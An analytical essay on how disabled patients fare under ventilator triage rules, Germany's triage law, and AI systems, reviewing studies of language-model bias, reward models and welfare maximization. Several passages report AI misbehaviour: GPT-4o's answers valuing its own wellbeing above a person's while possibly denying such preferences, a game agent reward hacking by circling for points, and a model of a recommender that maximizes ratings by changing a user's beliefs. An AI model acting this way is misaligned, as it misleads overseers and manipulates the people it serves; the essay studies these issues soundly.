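Some states had first written their rationing plans during the 2009 flu pandemic. In a typical plan, a triage officer who is not treating the patients scores each one for organ failure, adds points for certain diseases or a poor outlook, and offers ventilators to those with the lowest totals. The usual score is SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates the lungs, circulation, brain, kidneys, liver and blood clotting from 0 to 4 each, so the worst total is 24.

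Three surveys tallied what triage rules contained. The Association of Bioethics Program Directors surveyed hospital policies, as Caraccio and colleagues report. Piscitello and colleagues, cited in *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*, reviewed the 26 states that had public ventilator guidelines in 2020. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, examined the 32 states that had step-by-step procedures in June 2023.

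| Rule | Policies that had it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 95% | Hospitals, 2020 |
| Lower priority for patients who need more resources | 38.5% | Hospitals, 2020 |
| Statement that disability must not affect the decision | 26.9% | Hospitals, 2020 |
| Exclusion of some adults | 11 of 26 | States, 2020 |
| Exclusion of patients with listed conditions | 11 of 32 | States, 2023 |
| Lower priority, but no exclusion, for listed conditions | 8 of 32 | States, 2023 |
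| Estimate of survival after leaving hospital | 21 of 32 | States, 2023 |

The surveys covered different documents, so the table doesn't show a trend. Written rules also don't show what doctors did at the bedside. Half of the hospitals in the first survey had no official policy yet.

Some exclusions are easy to defend. Five of the 11 states that excluded patients in 2023 did so for conditions that kill almost at once, such as a cardiac arrest that doesn't respond to resuscitation. Others came close to excluding people for being disabled. In 2020 Tennessee excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily activities or permanent ventilation. Such a disease can weaken the muscles used for breathing, but a doctor can test for that directly, and needing help to get dressed is a poor measure of it.

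States also differed on how severe an illness had to be to lower a patient's priority. Ennis and colleagues found that Oklahoma gave lower priority to people with class II heart failure, a mild form, while New Mexico did so only for class IV, the most severe.

### Two points for not speaking

SOFA assesses the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors designed to measure acute brain injury. The scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A full score of 15 adds no points to the SOFA score, 13 or 14 adds 1, 10 to 12 adds 2, 6 to 9 adds 3, and a score below 6 adds 4.

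Two hypothetical patients, a man and a woman, have equally severe COVID-19, and both are awake and alert. The woman has cerebral palsy, has never spoken and uses a communication device. On the Glasgow Coma Scale, she scores 4 for her eyes, 1 for speech and 6 for movement. Her total of 11 adds 2 points to her SOFA score.

| Organ system | Man | Woman with cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
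| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 1 | 1 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 |
| Blood clotting | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | 0 | 2 |
| **SOFA score** | **5** | **7** |

If the protocol offers ventilators first to patients who score below 6, the man gets one and the woman has to wait. But she would have had the same 2 points the year before, when she was well, and they are unrelated to whether she will survive COVID-19. If cerebral palsy also prevented her from moving her hand when asked, her coma score might fall to 9 and her SOFA score would rise to 8.

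The error in this example is in the prediction of the woman's chances. Nobody has valued her life below the man's, so giving both patients a quality weight of 1 would change nothing. Counting only the change from her usual condition would correct the error. Her brain score would fall to 0, and the two patients would tie at 5. The hospital would save just as many lives as before, because the patients' chances were already equal.

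Zhu, Brenna and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*. Their argument is based on how the scales work, not on records of patients who lost a ventilator this way, so the size of the effect is unclear. Scores for other organs can have the same problem. Critics cited by Ennis and colleagues objected that SOFA is biased against Black patients with chronic kidney disease, whose kidney scores can be high before any infection.

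The Clinical Frailty Scale has a similar flaw, because people who have trouble moving or need daily help score as frailer even when their health is stable. Ontario's 2020 draft protocol included it among the criteria for excluding patients with a predicted risk of death above 80%. According to Zhu and colleagues, doctors were already using the protocol when a news article made it public, so disabled people had little chance to point out the flaw beforehand.

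### Years after discharge and days on the ventilator

Correcting for a patient's usual condition doesn't help when a rule depends on how long she is expected to live after leaving hospital. Of the 21 states with such a rule in 2023, six considered survival over one year, three over two years, and New Jersey and Pennsylvania over five years. Montana and Oklahoma considered ten-year survival for cancer patients.

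Suppose a man with muscular dystrophy has an 80% chance of surviving COVID-19 but will probably die within five years. Under a rule that considers five-year survival, he could lose the ventilator to someone with a 60% chance of surviving COVID-19 and a normal life expectancy. The hospital would accept a lower chance of saving a life to gain more years of life. That may be defensible, but it is a value judgment, and calling it prognosis obscures this.

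The forecasts are also unreliable. Ennis and colleagues point out that doctors predict survival poorly even within their own specialty, and that their predictions get worse the further ahead they look. One lung-function threshold for excluding people with cystic fibrosis appears to be based on survival data from the 1970s and 1980s, before treatment improved.

Slow recovery can also count against disabled patients. Some protocols allowed hospitals to take a ventilator from a patient who was not improving and give it to someone else. If a disability means that a patient needs 14 days to recover instead of 10, a hospital that checks on day 10 will record a failure even though the treatment is working. *Valuing lives*, a legal analysis from 2011, suggests that such a patient could claim extra time as a reasonable modification, which American disability law requires, but that the claim weakens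 as the extra time grows. The Hastings Center's *When It Comes to Rationing Disability Rights Law Prohibits More than Prejudice* argues that hospitals owe disabled patients at least some extra time, and that the amount depends on how scarce ventilators are.

The defence of counting resources is that it saves more lives. In 20 days, one ventilator can save one patient who needs it for 20 days or two who need it for ten days each, so a hospital that ignores this difference will let more people die. This reasoning involves no prejudice, but it applies only when patients actually differ in how long they need the ventilator. It doesn't justify ranking a patient lower because she uses oxygen at home, as some states' lists did.

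### The complaints of 2020 and what states changed

The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national group for people with intellectual disabilities, complained to HHS in March 2020 about ventilator criteria from 2010 under which people with "severe mental retardation" might be "poor candidates for ventilator support". Felt, Mitcham and colleagues (2021) note in *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* that the same passage acknowledged that people with significant neurological impairments can have productive, happy lives. It then told doctors to consider patients' social and professional functioning. Groups in other states, including Kansas, Tennessee and Washington, also filed complaints.

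HHS waived many rules to help hospitals respond to the pandemic, but *Respecting Disability Rights* points out that officials' emergency powers do not let them suspend protections against discrimination. The department's Office for Civil Rights responded to the complaints by ruling out decisions based on "stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgments about a person's relative 'worth'". This ban covered Alabama's wording, but a hospital could comply with it and still give the woman with cerebral palsy her 2 extra points. The office later worked with at least five states on their plans. In its February 2022 guidance, the office also advised against considering survival long after discharge, because long-term survival is hard to predict and probably unrelated to whether the treatment works.

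States revised their rationing criteria, but unevenly. Alabama said it had replaced its 2010 criteria with a new document. Felt and colleagues found that the new version repeatedly endorsed equal treatment but gave no specific instructions for ventilators. Utah had excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed daily help, but by 2023 its exclusions covered only patients close to death. Many states adjusted how they used SOFA scores. Minnesota deleted a phrase that gave lower priority to people with "ongoing resource demand", while Alaska, Arkansas and Michigan kept wording modelled on it. Kansas issued a new procedure that included a nine-point assessment of mobility. Ennis and colleagues concluded that many states still did not follow the 2022 guidance.

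### Germany's triage law

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began, and doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive-care and emergency specialists. On 16 December 2021, in a case brought by disabled people, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect them. Its order, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, required the legislature to act as soon as possible.

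The court accepted a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion, because it concerns whether treatment is likely to succeed and not the worth of a life. The court objected to using long-term survival, which would regularly put people with shorter life expectancies last and encourage doctors to guess who they are. DIVI's recommendations already used short-term survival and prohibited decisions based on disability. The court still saw a risk in their references to other illnesses and frailty, since a doctor might count a disability as an illness or a need for assistance as frailty.

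Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes the main rules of a law that Germany's parliament passed in December 2022. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and two experienced doctors had to agree after each examining the patients separately. Doctors could not take intensive care away from one patient to give it to another.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. Six of the eight judges held that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. They did not decide whether its criteria were acceptable. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, published the criticism that the court had first ordered "the legislature" to act and then ruled that the federal parliament was not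 the legislature with the power to do so.

The ban on moving ventilators from one patient to another remains disputed. It fully protects a disabled patient who recovers slowly, but once every bed is full, a new patient has to wait, however good her chances are. An earlier article on Verfassungsblog argued that the ban made the law's other rules practically irrelevant.

Germany still has the 2021 duty to protect disabled patients but no statute that fulfills it. The state health ministers agreed in June 2026 that one was necessary. According to the minutes of their meeting, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can act themselves or need a federal law.

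### Is saving the most lives fair?

The main defence of triage by prognosis is that it counts each person once. Suppose there are ten ventilators for 20 patients, none of whom can survive without one. Ten have an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and ten have a 40% chance. Treating the first group saves eight people on average, while a lottery saves six. Someone who didn't know which group she would be in would have a 40% chance of survival under triage by prognosis and 30% under the lottery. Unlike a QALY calculation, triage by prognosis doesn't favour a nondisabled patient over a disabled patient with the same chance of survival.

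Hellman and Nicholson (2020), in *Rationing and Disability*, nevertheless argue that the aim of saving as many lives as possible is itself flawed. Under it, nobody in the second group gets a ventilator, whereas a lottery would save two of them on average. If disabled people are more likely to be in that group, they will be at a disadvantage even if survival is predicted perfectly. Some advocates therefore asked Congress to ban comparisons of survival chances, according to Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 crisis triage* (2020).

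That demand goes too far when the difference is as large as 80% versus 40%, because a hospital would have to let two more people die to meet it. The demand is more persuasive when the difference is small. Critics objected that SOFA was not validated for COVID-19 and predicted deaths from it inaccurately, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one patient is more likely to survive. Sorting patients into broad groups and holding a lottery within each would lead to few additional deaths, if any.

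Short-term survival is a legitimate criterion if doctors assess each patient individually and disregard stable impairments. *PREparedness, REsponse and SySTemic transformation (PRE-RE-SyST)* (Jesus, Kamalakannan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people with Down's syndrome who have heart problems that lower their chance of surviving COVID-19. A doctor may consider the heart problems, as with any other patient, but not the syndrome. Excluding patients by diagnosis fails this test unless the condition makes death imminent. A frailty score that counts needing help with dressing also fails it. Prioritising patients by long-term survival can't be justified as a way to save the most lives, because it can favour a patient who is less likely to survive COVID-19. Expected use of resources is a defensible criterion only when the difference between patients is large and well supported, and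 after a disabled patient has had reasonable extra time.

An AI system that maximized the number of survivors would not weight patients by quality of life, but its survival predictions could still be biased. If doctors had given disabled patients less intensive treatment in the past, more of those patients would have died. A model trained on hospital records could then predict low survival for disabled patients and recommend withholding treatment again. Checking the model against the same records would not reveal the error, because they don't show how many of those patients would have lived with full treatment.

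## How language models value disabled lives

A model that predicts survival from hospital records has one defined task, but a general-purpose language model answers many kinds of questions, and someone could ask it to choose between two patients. Its choices may imply a set of quality weights, even though nobody gives it one. Researchers have tried to infer these weights from large numbers of forced choices.

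### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The researchers gave each model descriptions of two states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and in both orders, because some models express indifference by always picking the same letter. They then looked for the utilities, or numerical values, that best explained the answers:

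share of answers preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² measures how much that utility varies between answers. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which the GBD also uses to compare health states.

In the experiments on human lives, each outcome was that a certain number of people from one country survive a terminal illness. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve:

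U(N) = a × ln N + b

N is the number of survivors, *a* is how strongly the model's answers respond to that number, and *b* is how far they favour the country. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is:

exchange rate = e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a)

GPT-4o's answers valued saving one person from Japan about as much as saving ten from the United States, and saving one atheist about as much as saving ten Christians. In a separate test that used QALYs as the unit, its answers gave its own wellbeing more weight than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

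In this formula, a small preference can produce a high rate. If b₁ − b₂ is 0.6 and *a* is 1, the rate is 1.8. If *a* is only 0.25, because the model's answers barely depend on how many people survive, the same preference gives a rate of 11. A high rate can therefore reflect insensitivity to the number of survivors as much as favouritism.

The paper also reports that larger models' preferences are more consistent. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. If these models choose between patients just as consistently, they must violate at least one of the three principles in Beckstead and Ord's case of Alice and Beth, even though nobody chose which one.

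Mazeika and colleagues published rates for countries, religions and particular individuals, but none for disability. Their results therefore can't show what exchange rate GPT-4o's answers imply between disabled and nondisabled people's lives.

### Rewording the question

The main criticism of these rates concerns what the question means. Option A might be that 600 Christians survive a terminal illness and option B that 500 Muslims do, but neither option says what happens to the other group. One critic reran the experiment with the researchers' code and spelled out that the other group would die. GPT-4o's exchange rates fell sharply:

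| Exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic suggested that a model may treat the original question as asking which piece of news is better, rather than whom to save. News that someone survived an illness also reveals that the person was ill, which may be more surprising in one country than in another. A co-author of the paper replied that the team meant to compare states of the world, and that describing people "who would otherwise die" made the stakes clear enough. The co-author also reported that the rates moved much closer to 1 when the model reasoned before answering.

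Mazeika and colleagues had themselves tested GPT-4o with seven languages, typing errors, different labels and other phrasings, and its utilities correlated strongly across the versions. But a correlation can stay high even if every gap between groups shrinks by the same proportion, so these checks support the order in which the model ranks groups more than the size of any exchange rate. The effect of reasoning is reassuring for a system that reasons through each case, but less so for one that produces thousands of quick scores, because those may resemble the one-letter answers in the experiment.

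The ambiguity would be harder to avoid with disability. The news that ten blind people survived an illness also implies that ten people are blind. A model could prefer the news that ten sighted people survived because its answers treat blindness as bad, even if they value blind and sighted people's survival equally. A fair test would mention both groups in both options and change only which group survives. It would also have to state that all survivors would live equally long, since the model's answers might otherwise reflect a guess about life expectancy.

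### Patients with equal needs

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment, in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 allocated medical services between pairs of invented patients. Gandhi and Balas collected 30,618 choices from the model on 8 October 2025. The seven scenarios included an early appointment at a specialist clinic, a place in a home monitoring programme and a grant for rehabilitation technology. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. Only eight personal attributes varied, including race, age and occupation.

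The table shows how often the model would choose a patient over a 60-year-old white man with an hourly service job and no connections to the hospital, when the two differed in only one respect. A figure of 50% means the attribute made no difference.

| Difference | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Indigenous | 80.7% |
| Black | 66.3% |
| Asian | 62.8% |
| Non-binary | 60.0% |
| Woman | 56.8% |
| Unemployed | 47.4% |
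| Aged 90 | 41.1% |
| Major donor to the hospital | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | 30.6% |
| High-status job | 30.5% |

Most of these effects disadvantage privileged patients. In real hospitals, rich and well-connected patients sometimes get better access, so a model that copied human practice should have favoured the donor. Gandhi and Balas don't claim to know whether the reversal came from the training text, from later training against discrimination or from something else. They acknowledge that someone who gives priority to the worst off might defend part of the pattern, but they object that the weights were hidden and nobody had approved them.

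Disability was not one of the eight attributes, and the results don't show whether the model would favour or disfavour disabled patients. If it treated disability as it treated race, disabled patients would have an advantage. But it also chose unemployed patients slightly less often than hourly workers, and 90-year-olds much less often than 60-year-olds, so belonging to a disadvantaged group did not always help. The effect might also depend on the resource, since a model could favour a disabled patient for a rehabilitation grant and a nondisabled patient for a ventilator. None of the seven scenarios involved choosing who would live.

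The forced choice probably exaggerates the effects. When two patients have equal claims, a fair answer is to hold a lottery or ask a person to decide, but the model could do neither. Any remaining difference between the patients, or the order in which they appeared, could then break the tie. The model chose the first patient 76.6% of the time. Gandhi and Balas tested one model on one day, and they warn that the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

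### Wrong advice, childlike characters and cheerful posts

The direct evidence on disability concerns what models write, not whom they would save. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models 234 everyday questions, then repeated each in nine versions that mentioned different types of disability. One question was how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its variants was about children with vision impairments. Software scored the tone of each answer and how favourably it portrayed people. A separate language model graded qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness.

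When the question mentioned a disability, GPT-4o's answer had a worse tone in 51% of pairs, a less favourable portrayal in 57% and a lower grade in 49%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 59%, 56% and 29%. These shares are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because Panda and colleagues counted the pairs in which the disability answer scored at least 5% worse, but not the pairs in which it scored better. If the scores varied at random, the disability answer would still be worse in nearly half of the pairs. The tone software also uses a list of positive and negative words, so it may give a frank answer about pain a lower score.

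Average scores provide better evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the differences between ordinary questions and questions about visual impairment were too large to put down to chance. Models recommended captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Questions about speech impairments led to lower grades most often, in 48% of pairs. Larger models generally made fewer factual errors, but their tone and portrayals were no better.

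For *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (2026), Coffey, Krahn and colleagues had five models write 25,000 short stories about situations like crossing a street, playing a sport or going to work. Half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. The characters with intellectual disabilities tended to be younger, more dependent and more closely supervised, and had less say in decisions. The stories also often presented them as inspiring for doing ordinary things. Special Olympics, the sports organization that led the study, reports in *Is AI Fair?* (2026) that stories about people with intellectual disabilities were in some cases over 100 times more likely to have a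 paternalistic tone.

Some people with intellectual disabilities need a lot of support, so a story that shows this can be accurate. But the stories become misleading when nearly all of them show it, because many people with intellectual disabilities have jobs and make their own decisions. A weakness of the study's method is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the stories and also analysed them for bias, so any bias it failed to recognise could have affected both steps.

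Language models can also portray disabled lives too positively. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to imagine being disabled and write a social media post introducing themselves. They compared 1,080 of these posts with about 1,250 by disabled Reddit users. Depending on the model, 96% to 99.7% of the generated posts had a positive tone, while 53% of the Reddit posts had a negative one. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it was imitating someone with depression. Words like "journey", "community" and "grateful" were typical of the models' posts, while "job", "pain" and "doctor" were typical of the Reddit posts.

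The 53% is not an estimate of how many disabled people are unhappy. Many disabled people rate their lives as good when researchers ask them. About a sixth of the Reddit posts came from a forum on depression, where people often write because something has gone wrong, while the models were introducing themselves, which people usually do cheerfully. Still, these differences are unlikely to fully explain how much the models' posts left out pain, money trouble and medical care.

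Bombieri and colleagues also had the models write as "a person", with no disability mentioned. Those posts were more likely than the disability posts to cover careers, hobbies and adventures. For all three models, the disability posts contained more words associated with sadness and fewer associated with joy. The models' disabled characters were therefore more cheerful than real disabled people on Reddit but less cheerful than the models' other characters. Simply making the text more positive would not solve this. *ABLEist* (2025), an audit of six models in 2,820 hiring scenarios, counts inspirational and superhuman portrayals of disabled people as harms.

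The models named in these studies of answers, stories and posts, from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Newer models may give more accurate advice, as the larger models in AccessEval did, but AccessEval gives no reason to expect their portrayals of disabled people to improve at the same rate.

### How each error changes a welfare estimate

A system that maximizes wellbeing has to estimate how good people's lives are now and how much each action would improve them. Suppose a disabled woman rates her life satisfaction at 6 out of 10, and a personal assistant would raise it to 8. If the analyst sets death at 0, a language model's guess about her current satisfaction would affect two decisions:

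| Estimate of her satisfaction now | Ten more years of life, without an assistant | Ten years with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Too bleak: 4 | 40 WELLBYs | gain of 40 |
| Her own rating: 6 | 60 WELLBYs | gain of 20 |
| Too cheerful: 8 | 80 WELLBYs | gain of 0 |

The low estimate cuts the value the system places on saving her life by a third. The high estimate raises that value but gives the system no reason to provide a personal assistant. These errors do not cancel out across a population. If a model underestimates one person's satisfaction and overestimates another's, the average may be right even as the system denies the first person a ventilator and the second a personal assistant.

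When models estimate life satisfaction directly, their estimates seem to be too low. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared real survey answers with four models' predictions. Poor health and unemployment lowered satisfaction in the survey, but the models predicted even larger losses. Disabled people are more likely to be out of work, so a model could underestimate their satisfaction because of both their health and their unemployment. Bombieri and colleagues also cite a study in which models filled in questionnaires as if they were disabled people and gave lower life satisfaction scores. Disabled people in Britain do report lower satisfaction on average, so lower scores alone aren't evidence of bias, but the concern is that the models may exaggerate the gap.

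All four models also gave too little weight to how free people feel to run their own lives. A model that predicted satisfaction mainly from health and income would underestimate what the woman who has lived in an institution since she was 19 might gain from a home of her own.

### Models in place of survey respondents

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, and the interviews behind the current UK quality weights covered only a small share of the possible health states. A language model could rate all of them in an afternoon, and researchers could add details that the standard descriptions leave out, such as whether the person's building has a lift.

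*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this might work. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The values the model put on several features of a life, such as income, longevity and working conditions, were also similar to people's. The paper proposes using models to supplement existing methods.

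Predicting a person's choice better than another person does is easier than it sounds, because people disagree. A model can do it by always giving the majority's answer, and this would hide errors about a minority. Imagine 100 people, 15 of them disabled, who choose between a longer life using a wheelchair and a shorter life without one. Twelve of the 15 disabled people choose the longer life, and 68 of the other 85 choose the shorter one. In total, 71 people choose the shorter life. If a model always gives that answer, its record compares with that of a randomly chosen other person like this:

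| Whose choice they predict | Model | Random other person |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 71% right | 58% right |
| The 15 disabled people | 20% right | 37% right |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model is more accurate than another person overall but does much worse for disabled people. Another disabled person would be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.4 may do better than the model in this example, but the headline result of Abdel Haq and colleagues would be the same in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to report the model's accuracy for disabled people separately, on stories in which disability matters.

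Asking the model to answer as a disabled person may not correct the problem. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that writers rarely state their identity in the text that models learn from. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well not share it. A model imitating a blind person could therefore be repeating what sighted people write about blindness. Healthy people overestimated how much dialysis lowers mood, and a model trained on their writing could make the same mistake.

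When models imitate members of a group, they can also make them too similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models narrow the spread of wellbeing, though they largely preserve its relation to social and economic circumstances. If the same happens with disability, the label will determine too much of the answer, and a model might give two people with the same spinal injury the same score, however different their lives are.

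Mazeika and colleagues have already used simulated people to change a model's values. They trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. A larger language model played the citizens, six for each question. Their profiles, mostly drawn from census data, listed age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status, state and political party. They did not list disability, so the larger model was never instructed to answer as a disabled citizen.

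Whether GPT-5.4's answers are good enough to set quality weights depends on what the weights are for. A health service that wants the public's values might reasonably use a model to fill gaps in its survey, after checking the model's answers against new interviews, but it would also get the public's misconceptions about disability. A service that wants to know what life with a condition is like would need to compare the model's ratings with those of people who have the condition, rather than with the general public's.

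## A reward model trained on pooled preferences

A developer who never uses a QALY can still train an AI system to maximize a number with the same faults. Many chatbots are trained partly with a reward model, which scores answers by how likely human raters are to choose them. Raters read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer fits the reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

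### How choices become scores

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

share of raters who choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly. If A leads by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose A, and if A leads by 2.2, it predicts 90%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the training rule, a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each comparison, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.11 if *p* was 0.9 and 1.61 if it was 0.2, so training moves the scores towards whatever raters choose most often. The GBD's researchers scored health states in much the same way, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

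Imagine that a man who has just lost the use of his legs asks a chatbot what to expect. Answer A grieves with him and describes research into a cure. Answer B explains how to get an adapted flat and keep his job. Nondisabled people make up 85% of the raters and choose A 90% of the time. The other 15% are disabled and choose A 20% of the time. The pooled rate is:

(0.85 × 0.90) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.765 + 0.030 = 0.795

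| Raters | Choose A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled | 90% | 2.20 |
| Disabled | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 79.5% | 1.36 |

The reward model learns the last row. The data don't record who made each choice, so A gets the higher score for every user, including the disabled people who would have chosen B. Recruiting more disabled raters would make B win only if they made more than 57% of the choices. If they made half, the pooled rate for A would be 55% and A would still win.

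These numbers are invented, and they don't prove that B is the better answer, because a man in his first week of paralysis may want sympathy more than housing advice. But the score doesn't show that the raters disagreed sharply, or that their disagreement followed an important difference between them.

A standard way of cleaning the data could make things worse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that the Bradley-Terry model treats all raters equally, and describes an extension, CrowdBT, that also estimates how often each rater agrees with the correct choice. CrowdBT infers the correct choices from the raters' own choices, so if disabled raters opposed the majority this often throughout the data, it would class them as unreliable and might even count their votes for B as evidence for A.

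A preference label also records only which answer a rater chose, not why, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Some raters may have chosen A because it was warm, and others because they think of paralysis as a tragedy. The label is the same in both cases, so the reward model could learn to reward pity whenever a prompt mentions a wheelchair.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that pooling raters in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a rater places it above another answer. Suppose 85 raters put A first and B second, while 15 put B first and A last. With only these two answers, A wins by 85 points to 15. If the raters also compare five other answers, B wins by 515 to 510, because the 15 place all five above A. So the developer's selection of answers can change which one wins,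 and raters can gain by exaggerating how much they dislike a rival answer. The count also doesn't measure how strongly raters feel, so an answer that humiliates the 15 loses no more points than one they mildly dislike.

The best defence of reward models is that nobody meant them to measure welfare, but it fails when raters judge harm poorly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for their own lives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores can't show whether one person is better off than another. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their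 choices will almost certainly cause harm.

How developers recruit and instruct raters measurably affects the preferences they collect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, an open site where users vote on answers, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries, the less agreeable answer won more often, by 2.3 points. The study shows that "human preferences" can point in opposite directions in different datasets, though it did not look at disability.

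### What maximizing adds

In the example, raters chose B about one time in five. The finished chatbot may almost never write it. RLHF usually rewards a high score while penalizing departures from the original model's habits. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, the odds after ideal training are:

odds of A = e^(A's lead in score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the chatbot writes A 79.5% of the time, which matches the raters' votes. At β = 0.25, it writes A 99.6% of the time. With no penalty, it always writes A, so the minority view, which had a fifth of the votes, never appears in the output.

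Like the slight pain in the earlier example, a small difference in quality weight can decide who gets treatment. If a system gives a disabled patient a weight of 0.9 and a nondisabled patient a weight of 1, the nondisabled patient gets the last place whenever both would gain the same number of years. With ten places for ten disabled and ten nondisabled patients like these, all ten go to the nondisabled patients.

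The weight's effect depends on how similar the patients are otherwise. In the table, each patient's gain in years is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Without the weight, the disabled patient would win half of the contests, or tie if the gains were identical.

| Years each patient would gain | Contests the disabled patient wins |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0% |
| Between 9 and 11 | 11% |
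| Between 5 and 15 | 40% |

The weight therefore does the most harm when two patients have nearly equal claims, which is when a lottery seems fairest. A defender of maximizing can object that a lottery loses health, but the loss is small. Over 100 contests between patients who would each gain ten years, with the disabled patient's years weighted at 0.9, always choosing the nondisabled patient yields 1,000 QALYs and a lottery yields 950 on average. If the true weight is 1, and the 0.9 only reflects the public's mistaken guesses, the lottery loses no health.

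Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a well-known case of a nearly correct measure. Researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly collecting points without finishing the race. He adds that reward-maximizing systems fit most easily with moral theories that also maximize something. It may be harder to guarantee that such a system will respect rights, which is what disabled patients are asking for when they object to the 0.9.

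### When the system can change the person

Gabriel also considers AI that learns what people want by watching what they do. One of his objections is that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. He quotes Sen's remark that people with few opportunities "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others, and warns that the resulting data may reflect entrenched discrimination. A system that only observed the woman who has lived in an institution since she was 19 would conclude that she wanted to stay, whether or not her preference was adaptive.

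A system that acts on people's preferences can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the AI system's action can change both the world and the person's state of mind, so the same person can rate the same event differently at different times. In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at 100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his ratings scores highest by changing him.

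The model gives an uncomfortable result when applied to care planning. Suppose a wheelchair user can't leave her flat because the building has no lift. With a lift, she would rate her life at 7 every year. If she were instead given a programme that persuaded her to accept staying in, she would rate the first year at 3 and every later year at 8.

| Years planned for | Lift | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
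| 4 | 28 | 27 |
| 6 | 42 | 43 |
| 10 | 70 | 75 |

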